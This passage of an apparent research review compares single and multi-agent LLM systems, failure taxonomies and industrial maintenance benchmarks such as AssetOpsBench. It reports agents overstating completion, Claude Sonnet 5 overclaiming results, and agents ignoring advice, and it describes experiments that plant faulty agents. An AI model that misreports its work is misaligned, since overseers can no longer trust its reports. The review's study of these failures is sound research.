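Sebin and colleagues applied the 14 modes to 310 traces from newer models. A single agent diagnosed faults in cloud computing services from logs and measurements, a task closer to fault-finding in a plant than writing a chess game is. Gemini 3 Flash found 75.5% of the root causes on average, Kimi K2 28.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 12.4%.

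Failed runs by Gemini, the stronger model, contained 2.6 failure modes on average, compared with 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Loss of conversation history appeared in 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces, 7% of Kimi K2's and none of Gemini's. Mismatches between reasoning and action appeared in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces and 31% of Gemini's. Both problems seem to become less common as models improve.

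Step repetition, the most common failure mode in the Berkeley data, was a poor warning sign of failure. It appeared in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, because repeating a measurement is often how an agent finds out whether a service has stabilised.

Of the failure categories, faulty checking has held up best. Sebin and colleagues found incorrect verification 52% more often in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones, although they list it as fatal in one place and recoverable in another. Part of the link comes from the definition, because an agent that declares success in a failed run has almost certainly checked its work incorrectly.

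Studies of even harder work found the same weakness. In Sowietzki and colleagues' software tasks, checking was the main problem in 86% of Gemini 3 Flash's failures when it worked without advice. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses a different list of failures to examine runs on 100 research tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's most frequent failure was recognising a problem but not correcting it, which happened in 82 runs. It overclaimed its results in 77 runs.

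Sebin and colleagues recommend taking the final check away from the model and requiring evidence from a tool, such as an alert that has cleared. In a dairy, for example, ordinary software would read a temperature log before the agent could close a batch. This works only where someone can define success in advance.

Adding a second agent to catch errors introduces new failures. Under the learned controller, checking failures fell to 34% of Magentic-One's remaining failures on the software tasks, but ignored advice rose to 58%. Human reviewers confirmed that the working agent had received relevant advice and not acted on it. Across all the experiments, ignored input accounted for 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in the Berkeley data. The counting methods may differ, but a difference that large probably reflects the addition of an adviser, which gives the working agent advice it can ignore.

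### Revising the catalogue

A general catalogue misses failures specific to a particular system. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts problems from published research and from developers' reports on the code-sharing site GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases fell into types with no counterpart among the 14 modes. A direct check of 50 cases found 78%, but the two methods disagreed on 14 of them, so the exact share is uncertain. Many of these cases arose while people were building, connecting or maintaining systems. Wang and colleagues' case, in which an outside content filter crashed Magentic-One's orchestrator, is a failure of this sort.

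Members of the Berkeley group have since moved away from a fixed list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a method in which language models read a system's own traces and write a list of failures for it. Four model annotators then apply the list to further traces, and the method revises the list until their average agreement (kappa) reaches 0.75. When lists for six different fields were compared, two lists shared on average only 14% of the entries that appeared in either.

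Whether a tailored list is worth the trouble depends on how much better it works. In one test, an agent running on GPT-5 paused during 50 software repairs to look for mistakes in its own work:

| What guided the agent's self-check | Repairs completed |
|---|---|
| No self-check | 50% |
| Free-form criticism | 60% |
| The 14 Berkeley modes | 68% |
| A list made from the system's own traces | 70% |

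The last step makes a difference of one repair. In a different setup with Claude Haiku 4.5, the tailored list had a slightly larger advantage, averaging 70.7% to 67.3% over three runs. A plant could get most of the benefit by starting with the 14 modes and adding its own failures as they occur, such as a sensor that reports its last value after losing power.

### Finding the agent responsible

Researchers use the term failure attribution for locating a failure, which is a separate problem from naming it. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines it as identifying the responsible agent and the step at which the failure became unrecoverable. The usual test is Who&When, which according to *DeFA* (2026) holds 184 failed runs with annotated answers. Some runs come from automatically generated teams and the rest from hand-designed ones.

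*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the first methods identified the exact step in 25.5% of the automatic cases and 8.8% of the hand-built ones. The method in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) maps how earlier steps influenced later ones. With Claude Opus 5, it found the exact step in 55.2% of automatic cases and 29.3% of hand-built ones, and the agent in 71.2% and 63.8%. Opus 5 found the exact step in 42.4% and 25.9% when simply asked to go through the trace step by step, so much of the progress seems to come from better models.

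Even these scores may be too high. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* warns that the marked steps tend to fall in predictable positions in a trace, so a method can score points by guessing a likely position. It therefore reports only how much a method improves on such guessing. The human labels can also be wrong. In Wang and colleagues' study, labellers blamed 21 crashes on an agent that had not caused them. Some runs have no single correct label because several causes can interact, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run.

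This limits a repair that looked promising earlier, restoring an agent to a saved state from before its mistake. On a hand-built team of agents, the best of these methods identifies the wrong step about seven times in ten. If the mistake happened before the identified step, the restored agent starts again with the error already in its records.

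## A controlled comparison of one agent with several

To find out whether work needs a team of agents, somebody has to give the same tasks to one agent and to several, because records of failed team runs do not show this. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports the broadest such comparison so far. The revised version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark (a set of test tasks) and one way of organising the agents. The nine main models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from 2025 or earlier.

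### The five structures

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

| Structure | How it works | Turns per task | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything and keeps the whole history. | 7.2 | none |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate as peers for three rounds and settle on an answer. | 26.1 | 263% |
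| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds. The workers do not message each other. | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages. | 44.3 | 515% |

A turn is one round of reasoning and response. Coordination overhead is the proportion of extra turns a team takes:

*O* = (*T*ₙ − *T*₁) / *T*₁

Here *T*ₙ is the team's number of turns and *T*₁ the single agent's. For a centralised team, (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 gives 285%.

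This overhead is the increase in turns, although Kim and colleagues sometimes describe it as a count of messages. Independent agents exchange no messages, and their 58% overhead is the rise from 7.2 turns to 11.4. Decentralised teams sent 0.41 messages per turn, centralised teams 0.39 and hybrid teams 0.24. Multiplied by the number of turns, each rate comes to about eleven messages per task, so the hybrid teams' extra turns did not come from sending more messages.

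Every structure received the same tools and task instructions. Kim and colleagues report that they also matched total computation, but the match looks loose. Their published settings allow a single agent ten iterations, while a centralised team's three workers can each take three iterations in each of five rounds, for a total of 45. Single agents and centralised teams also had nearly the same average success rate, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token (a fragment of text that models read or write), so the teams must have used more tokens. Any resulting bias favours the teams, so their losses are stronger evidence than their gains.

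### Financial analysis and crafting

The table gives each benchmark's best and worst team. The team figures are changes relative to the single agent's success rate, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
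| WorkBench | Office jobs such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Computer administration by typed command | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

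The centralised team raised success on financial questions from 34.9% to 63.1%, while independent agents cut success on crafting tasks from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, which is of little use for choosing a structure for a particular job.

The traces suggest why the two extremes differ. In one crafting task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved six blocks into the grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The team still used its budget on messages about the task.

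On a question about a company merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's official filings, and then explored sources one by one without covering enough of them. In the centralised team, three workers researched the question without having to wait for one another. One covered the news and regulatory material, one the filings and one the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

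Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task splits into parts that agents can do in parallel, and hurt when each step depends on the one before. This is plausible, but they identified which tasks split well after seeing the results. Their score for task complexity does not separate the two cases (0.407 for finance and 0.419 for crafting), and they based it partly on how teams had performed. Some of the gain in finance may also come from extra computation, since a limit of ten iterations is tight for a question that needs many searches.

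### Predicting the best structure

Kim and colleagues then fitted an equation to all 260 configurations to predict success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and measures of coordination such as overhead. On configurations kept out of the fit, the equation had an *R*² of 0.373, meaning it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success. A much simpler equation using only general ability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so the coordination measures added very little.

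The same equation correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the configurations left out of the fit, compared with 20% for random guessing. The two results are compatible because choosing a structure only requires ranking the options correctly. For example, if the equation predicts 50% for a single agent and 40% for a team, but the true figures are 30% and 20%, both predictions are 20 points too high but the single agent is still correctly ranked first.

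However, the test configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues applied the equation to three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, it wrongly selected the hybrid team each time. It predicted 56% success for that team, which achieved between 39% and 44%. A plant's tasks would be further from the original benchmarks than these tests were.

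The evidence is weak for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that teams of agents do worse on tasks with many tools. The question matters in industry because an agent in a plant might have dozens of tools. Kim and colleagues argue that dividing a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to work out how to use many tools. But WorkBench has the most tools, 16, and its teams lost less than those on Terminal-Bench, which has two. Each of the six benchmarks also has a different number of tools, so the equation cannot separate the effect of tools from the effects of other differences between the benchmarks. The *p*-value, the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if there were no real effect, rises from 0.002 to 0.205 once the calculation allows for this.

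The sign of the coefficient, taken alone, also contradicts the stated conclusion. The equation multiplies the number of tools by efficiency, which is success divided by the relative number of turns, and gives the product a coefficient of −0.096. Single agents have by far the highest efficiency, so a negative coefficient means that they do worse relative to teams as the number of tools grows. In their own worked example, Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralised team for a task with 16 tools.

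**Strong single agents.** The paper's best-known rule is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In the equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*b*

where *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. This is zero at *b* = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to 45%. The position of the threshold is uncertain, because the estimate of 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The term with 0.236, which carries the rule, also loses its statistical significance once the calculation allows for configurations sharing a benchmark (*p* rises from 0.004 to 0.105). The related result that survives is that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. That would be true even if teams never lost anything.

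In a more direct check, the best team did better than the single agent when the single agent scored below 45% and worse when it scored above, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and software benchmark. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so chance could make this rule appear to hold even if neither were better. Suppose a single agent and a team both truly succeed half the time, and the team solves 10 of 20 tasks. The team will seem 10 points worse if the single agent happens to solve 12, and 10 points better if the single agent happens to solve 8.

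Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, express the problem as a formula. Let *β* be the true slope of the team's gain against the single agent's ability, and *λ* the share of the variation in measured ability that is real and not luck. Plotting the gain against the measured success rate then gives a slope of

*λβ* − (1 − *λ*)

If ability has no effect (*β* = 0) and a fifth of the variation is luck (*λ* = 0.8), the slope is still −0.2. The 45% rule may be roughly right, since a strong agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, but it is too uncertain to use as a design cut-off.

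### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, interprets these figures as ratios of failure rates, which would mean that an independent team fails about 17 times as often as one agent.

The actual ratio of failure rates is a separate measure in the paper:

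*A* = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeed on 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents on 46.6%, so the ratio of their failure rates is 63.0 / 53.4 = 1.18. For centralised teams the ratio is almost exactly 1. It cannot be 17.2, because single agents already fail 53.4% of tasks, and even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.87 times as often.

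The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. This description fits independent teams badly, since their agents do not coordinate and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. The measure also had no detectable effect of its own on success when included in the equation. Neither figure is suitable for a plant's risk calculation.

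A short proof limits how much a team can multiply failures. Banu includes a version of it in the same paper. Suppose *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, the same as a single agent, and the team fails only if at least one of them errs. Let *E*ᵢ be the event that agent *i* errs. The union bound states that the probability of at least one event is no more than the sum of their probabilities:

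*P*(*E*₁ or *E*₂ or … or *E*ₙ) ≤ *P*(*E*₁) + *P*(*E*₂) + … + *P*(*E*ₙ) = *np*

The sum can overestimate the team's chance of failure but not underestimate it, because it counts a task more than once when several agents err on it. Dividing by *p* shows that the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as a single agent. Unlike the chain formula, this bound does not require errors to be independent.

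If three agents each err on 10% of tasks and any error makes the team fail, the team fails on at most 30% of tasks. It fails on 27.1% (1 − 0.9³) if the errors are independent, and on 10% if all three agents always err on the same tasks. Banu adds a reviewer that catches half of each agent's errors, which lowers the 27.1% to about 14.3%.

The assumptions can fail in practice. Agents that share a fixed budget may each do worse than a single agent would, and a garbled handover can spoil correct work. Either problem can push a team's failure rate above the bound of *n* times the single agent's rate. When a team exceeds that bound, worse agents or bad handovers must be part of the cause, because adding agents that fail at the usual rate could not exceed it.

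### Teams with a planted fault

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) corrupted one agent at a time in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to see how far one error spreads. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it would introduce subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear teams, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams of peers and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams.

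In the hierarchical teams, the top agent saw several attempts at the same task, so it could notice when one differed from the others. The exact ranking may not hold for other systems, because the study tested only two systems per structure, and these also differed in their roles and number of agents. The type of task mattered about as much as the structure. Scores fell by 22.6% on programming but only 4.7% on translation, where one wrong line does less harm. In the two most vulnerable systems, letting agents challenge one another's messages and adding an inspector recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

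A test on 2026 models seems to reverse the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the agents unchanged but made the messages between them late, incomplete, corrupted, outdated or missing. Across 15,882 such faults, flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones.

In the hierarchy that Zhou and colleagues built, one supervisor received evidence from one worker by a single route. Their flat team was a chain with a second route that carried the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. Both experiments therefore support giving the deciding agent a second source, whatever the structure is called. Switching to the two-route design rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

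A second route made almost no difference when the fault struck before the routes divided. When the same fault hit both routes, a common-cause failure, the flat team failed all 18 of its runs. The scoring exaggerates the contrast, because it counted some runs with the right final answer as failures when the evidence was missing.

The most worrying faults were incomplete messages that looked normal. In 76.2% of the failures they caused, nothing in the system signalled a problem at the time. Checking for missing evidence helped when the system could then fetch a fresh copy from an unaffected source, but resending the corrupted message did not help. For example, if a dairy's temperature log arrives with an hour missing, the checking agent should reread the sensor's own record rather than ask the sending agent for the file again.

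### Tests on newer models

Teams still helped with web research on the three newer models that Kim and colleagues tried. The best team beat the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3 Flash. The single agents had succeeded 45%, 36% and 34% of the time, respectively, so the results fit the 45% rule, though they come from only one benchmark.

Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, in conversations with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. They published their plan in advance and used six smaller models, including Gemini 3 Flash. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, a database agent that had sole access to the tools, and a policy adviser. Of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed their technical checks, the single agent did better in 12 and tied in one. In two of the 13, the single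 agent succeeded only about a third of the time. The rule predicts that a team should help in such cases, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without its token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these two cases, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did, and still trailed by 10 points in the other.

The team had a serious design flaw. Its orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as issued, and some of its orders named tools that did not exist. Showing it the definitions raised the share to 13 of 18 in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Their result is therefore evidence against this particular team, and a better one might or might not have beaten the single agent. A plant could easily introduce the same flaw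 when it connects an orchestrator to agents from different suppliers.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with five team designs on questions that require linking several facts, giving both sides the same number of tokens for reasoning. It reports that the single agent did as well or better unless something impaired its use of the material it was given. A team may therefore be worthwhile when the records are too long or cluttered for one agent to use well.

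*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on typed-command tasks. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate size, and adding agents helped only if the model was already good enough. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak agents benefit most from working in teams. Of the tasks that each version solved, it solved fewer than half consistently from run to run. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in larger trained groups, public messages grew faster than the number of agents, while code output grew more slowly. It also notes that one of the largest runs by a leading laboratory included no single-agent attempt, so the team's contribution is unknown.

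### What carries over to a plant

None of the six original benchmarks involves equipment, live sensor readings or irreversible actions, so the percentages from the finance and Minecraft benchmarks should not go into a business case for a factory. Maintenance tests that compare a supervising agent with one that plans in advance are closer to industrial work.

A plant can use the same method before buying a team of agents, by running past cases through both the team and a single agent with the same tools and total budget. It should count dangerous errors as well as successes, because average performance can improve even as rare, dangerous errors become more common.

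The distinction between parallel and sequential work is also a sensible starting point for choosing between one agent and several. If customers complain of sour milk, separate agents could examine the cleaning records, laboratory results and tanker deliveries at the same time. Restarting the pasteuriser is sequential, because each step depends on the temperature and valve positions left by the previous one. A single agent should handle the whole restart, unless ordinary control software already does.

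If the 45% rule is even roughly right, any agent reliable enough to act without approval would be far above the threshold, so adding more agents would be unlikely to raise its average success. A plant might still want a second agent to keep authority separate. For example, one agent could propose a change and another, with access to different sensors, could block it.

A plant that builds a team and wants to save money may do better to use a cheaper, weaker model as the orchestrator and stronger models as the workers. In a small trial on web research, Kim and colleagues found this arrangement better than the reverse for all three model families. With Claude models, it succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the reverse. Centralised teams that mixed models still averaged 12.6 points below teams that used the stronger model throughout.

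## Maintenance agents tested on industrial chillers

IBM's AssetOpsBench compares ways of organising agents on industrial maintenance work. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *AssetOpsBench* that they spent 18 months with reliability engineers writing 141 questions, or scenarios, about the cooling equipment of a real data centre. The equipment consists of four chillers, which produce cold water, and two air-handling units, which use cold water to cool air. The results below come from the paper's 2026 version.

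The agents work in a simulated environment, where they can look up records and recommend maintenance but cannot operate a chiller. Their data comprise 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders (records of maintenance jobs) covering 11 years, and 53 descriptions of how parts fail. Four specialist agents divide the work:

- The sensor agent finds equipment and fetches its readings.
- The failure agent works out which sensors could reveal which faults.
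- The time-series agent makes forecasts and looks for abnormal readings.
- The work-order agent writes and runs its own code to analyse the maintenance history.

Of the 141 scenarios, 99 need one specialist and 42 need several.

### A chiller that was switched off

In Scenario 507, the agent is asked how much energy Chiller 9 will use in the week of 27 April 2020. It has to work out that "energy" means the power-input sensor, fetch the recent readings, and notice that they are all zero from 20 to 25 April. The chiller was off, so the expected answer is that the data cannot support a forecast.

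An agent that simply completes the steps can pass the zeros to a forecasting tool and report whatever number comes out. A forecast of zero would be wrong as soon as somebody switched the chiller on, even if it is arguably fair for a machine that has been off all week. The readings don't show when the chiller might be switched on.

Scenario 511 has nearly the same wording as 507 but asks for a forecast based on the week of 27 April, and the agent is expected to produce one rather than refuse as in 507. An agent that always refuses or always forecasts would therefore fail one of the two. Chethan Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents*, extended the benchmark to power transformers. Their software can also generate questions that an agent should decline, for example because the equipment does not exist or the evidence is missing.

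### A supervisor or a fixed plan

Patel and colleagues tested seven models under two kinds of orchestration. In the first, a supervisor calls specialist agents as tools and uses each result to choose the next step. In the second, a planner writes all the steps in advance, a reviewer checks the plan, and an orchestrator passes the steps to the specialists.

| | Supervisor | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
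| Best task completion by any model | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, task completion | 65% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1, steps when one specialist is needed | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1, steps when several are needed | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, time when several are needed | 137 s | 377 s |

Scenario 507 suggests why the supervisor did better. A sensible plan would be to find the sensor, fetch the readings and run the forecast. The readings are zero, but the planner writes its plan before they are fetched, whereas a supervisor receives them before it chooses the next step. GPT-4.1's plans were also barely longer for tasks that needed several specialists, so they may have lacked necessary steps.

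This is evidence against one version of planning in advance, but other versions could include checks or allow revisions. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) collects 14 extensions of AssetOpsBench, mostly student projects. In one, on transformers, changing only the orchestration raised the pass rate from 43.2% to 55.5%. The orchestration options included a plan with added verification and a method in which the agent asks itself follow-up questions.

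The supervisor also beat a single agent. Llama 4 Maverick completed 59% of scenarios as a supervisor with specialists, but only 27% when one agent had all the tools and worked examples in a single prompt. This looks like stronger evidence for teams than most of Kim and colleagues' results. However, the single agent called ready-made tools, while the team's work-order specialist could write code, so the two differed in more than the number of agents. Worked examples mattered even more than orchestration. Removing them cut GPT-4.1's success on 65 single-specialist tasks from 80% to about a third.

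### Work orders

Granite 3.3 8B, a small IBM model, completed 52 of 65 tasks on sensors, failures and time series, but only 2 of 36 on work orders. The larger Llama 3.3 70B completed 50 of the first group and 7 of the second. An overall average would hide how much worse both models were at work orders. Patel and colleagues suggest using small models for sensing and diagnosis, and a more capable one for planning and coordination.

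Work orders are hard to analyse partly because of how people write them. The chiller records in Zhou and Patel (2026), *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, were full of jargon and incomplete descriptions, and had no labels for the type of fault. Zhou and Patel used a language model and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, then labelled the old records with them. Their agent needed these labels to count how often a fault recurred or check whether an alarm usually came before it. An error in the labelling would therefore affect every later count, even if the agent's code was correct.

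### Claims of completion

To see how runs fail, Patel and colleagues used a language model to sort 881 traces from the supervisor version by the 14 failure modes of Cemri and colleagues. Failure to ask for clarification appeared about 10% of the time, so they let specialists ask the supervisor questions during a task. This small design change raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%, a gain of about ten scenarios. That put it one percentage point ahead of GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 was tested without the change.

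The language model could also propose up to two new failure modes per trace. It found 160 cases of ineffective error recovery and 122 of overstated completion, in which an agent reports success on a task that is unfinished or done wrong. The paper reports the 122 cases as 23.8%, apparently of all newly proposed failures, since 122 cases can cover at most 14% of the traces.

A specialist agent that overstates its work misleads the supervisor above it, just as a tool does when it wrongly returns "done". Newer models still overstate their work. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, overclaimed research results. The remedy that Sebin and colleagues recommend would also work here. Ordinary software could check that a work order exists before the supervisor treats the job as done.

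### Who marks the answers

Another language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grades the agent's work in each scenario. It receives the question, a description of the expected answer, and the agent's reasoning and response. It then answers yes or no to whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data, and reached a correct result. It grades each run five times, and the score is the average.

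The five markings agreed about 97% of the time, so the judge is consistent. Four experts marked 40 tasks to test whether it was also accurate. GPT-4.1, another candidate judge, matched them 69% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.44. Patel and colleagues chose Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with the experts substantially better. They report kappas of 0.62 for task completion, 0.79 for data retrieval and 0.71 for the result, but do not make clear whether these measure the judge's agreement with the experts or the experts' agreement with one another.

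Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own output. A bias toward its own style could have raised its scores, although GPT-4.1 still came first in the main comparison.

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark on predicting equipment failures, found weaker agreement. Its AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. The judge rated how realistic, difficult and correct the test questions were, so the result does not directly show how well it would mark answers. Even so, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* sensibly concludes from it that every such benchmark needs at least one check that does not depend on a language model.

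### Success on every attempt

Wan and colleagues counted the tasks that a model solved on all five attempts. The general form of this measure, pass^*k*, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@*k* requires only one success in *k* attempts.) If an agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and its attempts are independent, then

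pass^*k* = average of *p*ᵢᵏ over all tasks

If every task had a 65% chance of success, five successes in a row would happen 0.65⁵ = 11.6% of the time, or about 12%. But tasks differ, and the same 65% average can come from very different mixtures:

| Tasks averaging 65% | Success on all five attempts |
|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 65% of the time | 12% |
| Half succeed 95% of the time, half 35% | 39% |
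| 65% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 65% |

In the second row, the easy tasks succeed five times in a row 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and the hard ones 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵), which averages 39%. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise the result, because the average of the fifth powers is never smaller than the fifth power of the average. GPT-4.1's true rate of five successes in a row therefore lies between 12% and 65%. It is probably well above 12%, given how unevenly the smaller models did on different kinds of task.

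Patel and colleagues define the measure but report only pass^1, the ordinary success rate. Grading one run five times does not show whether the agent would succeed repeatedly, since it made only one attempt. The mix of easy and harder tasks matters more to a plant than the average success rate. In the second row, the plant could give the agent the easy half and keep people on the rest, if it can tell beforehand which tasks are easy.

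### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick both date from April 2025. The AssetOpsBench paper evaluates GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on how closely their plans resemble a reference plan. A good plan in different words can score badly on this measure, so the scores are weak evidence of whether these models would complete more scenarios.

The successor benchmarks tested newer models, but on different questions. Li and colleagues wrote 99 scenarios about eight kinds of equipment, including aircraft engines, bearings, motors and batteries but not chillers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. Most failures involved correct tool calls in the wrong order. Li and colleagues cite 85% as a typical industry threshold for unsupervised use. That seems low, because it allows about one wrong answer in seven, and a wrong answer could send a crew to the wrong machine.

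The newest results come from *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 300 questions about power equipment. Software generated the records for 761 devices from explicit rules, so it can also check the answers without an AI judge. The best model reached 74.2% accuracy.

The models had five minutes and 50 tool calls per question, so more time might have raised the scores. The figure cannot be compared with GPT-4.1's 65% because the questions, data and marking all differ. It does show that strong models still had difficulty combining readings, rules and written reports in 2026.

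### How much of the failure lies in the data?

Some questions are hard for a language model only because of how the data are stored. To count a chiller's faults in 2019, an agent working from documents may have to find every relevant record, check the dates and count the faults. A database can return the exact count with one query.

In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested a knowledge graph on 139 of the AssetOpsBench scenarios. The graph is a database that stores the records as items, such as chillers, sensors and faults, together with the links between them. The language model only had to translate each question into a query and explain the result. With GPT-4, the pass rate was 82%, compared with 65% for the original arrangement. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both reached 83%.

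The gain is smaller under IBM's marking scheme, where GPT-4.1 with the graph scored 70.8% for task completion, against IBM's 65%. Even this comparison used a different judge. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru improved their instructions to the model over three versions, using the same scenarios they used for the final score. They are affiliated with the database product they tested, and each result comes from a single run.

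The original system failed 35% of the scenarios. A gain of 18 points from better data access would remove about half of those failures, and a gain of 6 points would remove about a sixth. The true share could lie outside this range because the new system changed the prompts and the query method as well as the storage.

The first version with the graph scored 55%, below the original system, partly because its description of the database gave the model the wrong field names. Correcting the description raised the score on failure-mode questions from 30% to 93%. A plant that buys a better database but documents it badly could therefore get worse results than before.

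Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also report 99% for a version with no language model, in which hand-written rules recognise each type of question. In 53 of the 139 cases, the rules supplied an answer without consulting the graph. This shows that programmers can write good answers to questions they have already seen, which is useful for a plant's routine queries but does not measure an agent's ability.

Tests on battery data also support the broader point about data access. Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same battery evidence either through calculation tools or as searchable text. On questions phrased the way an operator might ask them, it succeeded 80.6% of the time with the tools and 48.6% with the text. It predicted remaining battery life correctly in all three runs for five of five scenarios with the tools and one of five with the text.

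The layer between the agent and the data can also introduce errors. One project in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* saved time by reusing answers to earlier questions. About a quarter of the matches between new and earlier questions were wrong, largely because similar wording can refer to different machines. For example, a question about pump B in a dairy might receive yesterday's answer about pump A. A better model would not prevent this, because the system returns the stored answer before the model processes the question.

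### From one machine to another

AssetOpsBench also tested the supervisor arrangement on other equipment. On 42 scenarios from a production use case based on work orders, it was nearly perfect, and an expert confirmed over 90% of the answers. It completed only 4 of 15 scenarios (26.7%) about faults in a metro train's air compressor. With so few scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 52%, but even the top of that range is far below the production result.

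Patel and colleagues do not explain the difference. The production scenarios came from work orders, where small models did worst, so the type of record cannot be the whole reason. More likely, the production system answers a narrow set of questions using data and tools prepared for them, while the compressor scenarios require diagnosis from less familiar sensor data. Li and colleagues found a similar drop, from 84.1% on familiar scenarios to 42.7% when an agent set up for bearings had to diagnose motors.

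*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether good scores carry over to unseen scenarios. The 149 registered teams all used the same Llama 3 70B model. The organisers scored entries on 11 public scenarios and then on 11 hidden ones about new kinds of equipment. Among the 13 teams with results for carrying out plans, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was −0.13, indistinguishable from zero. The leader on the public scenarios fell from 72.7% to 45.5% on the hidden ones.

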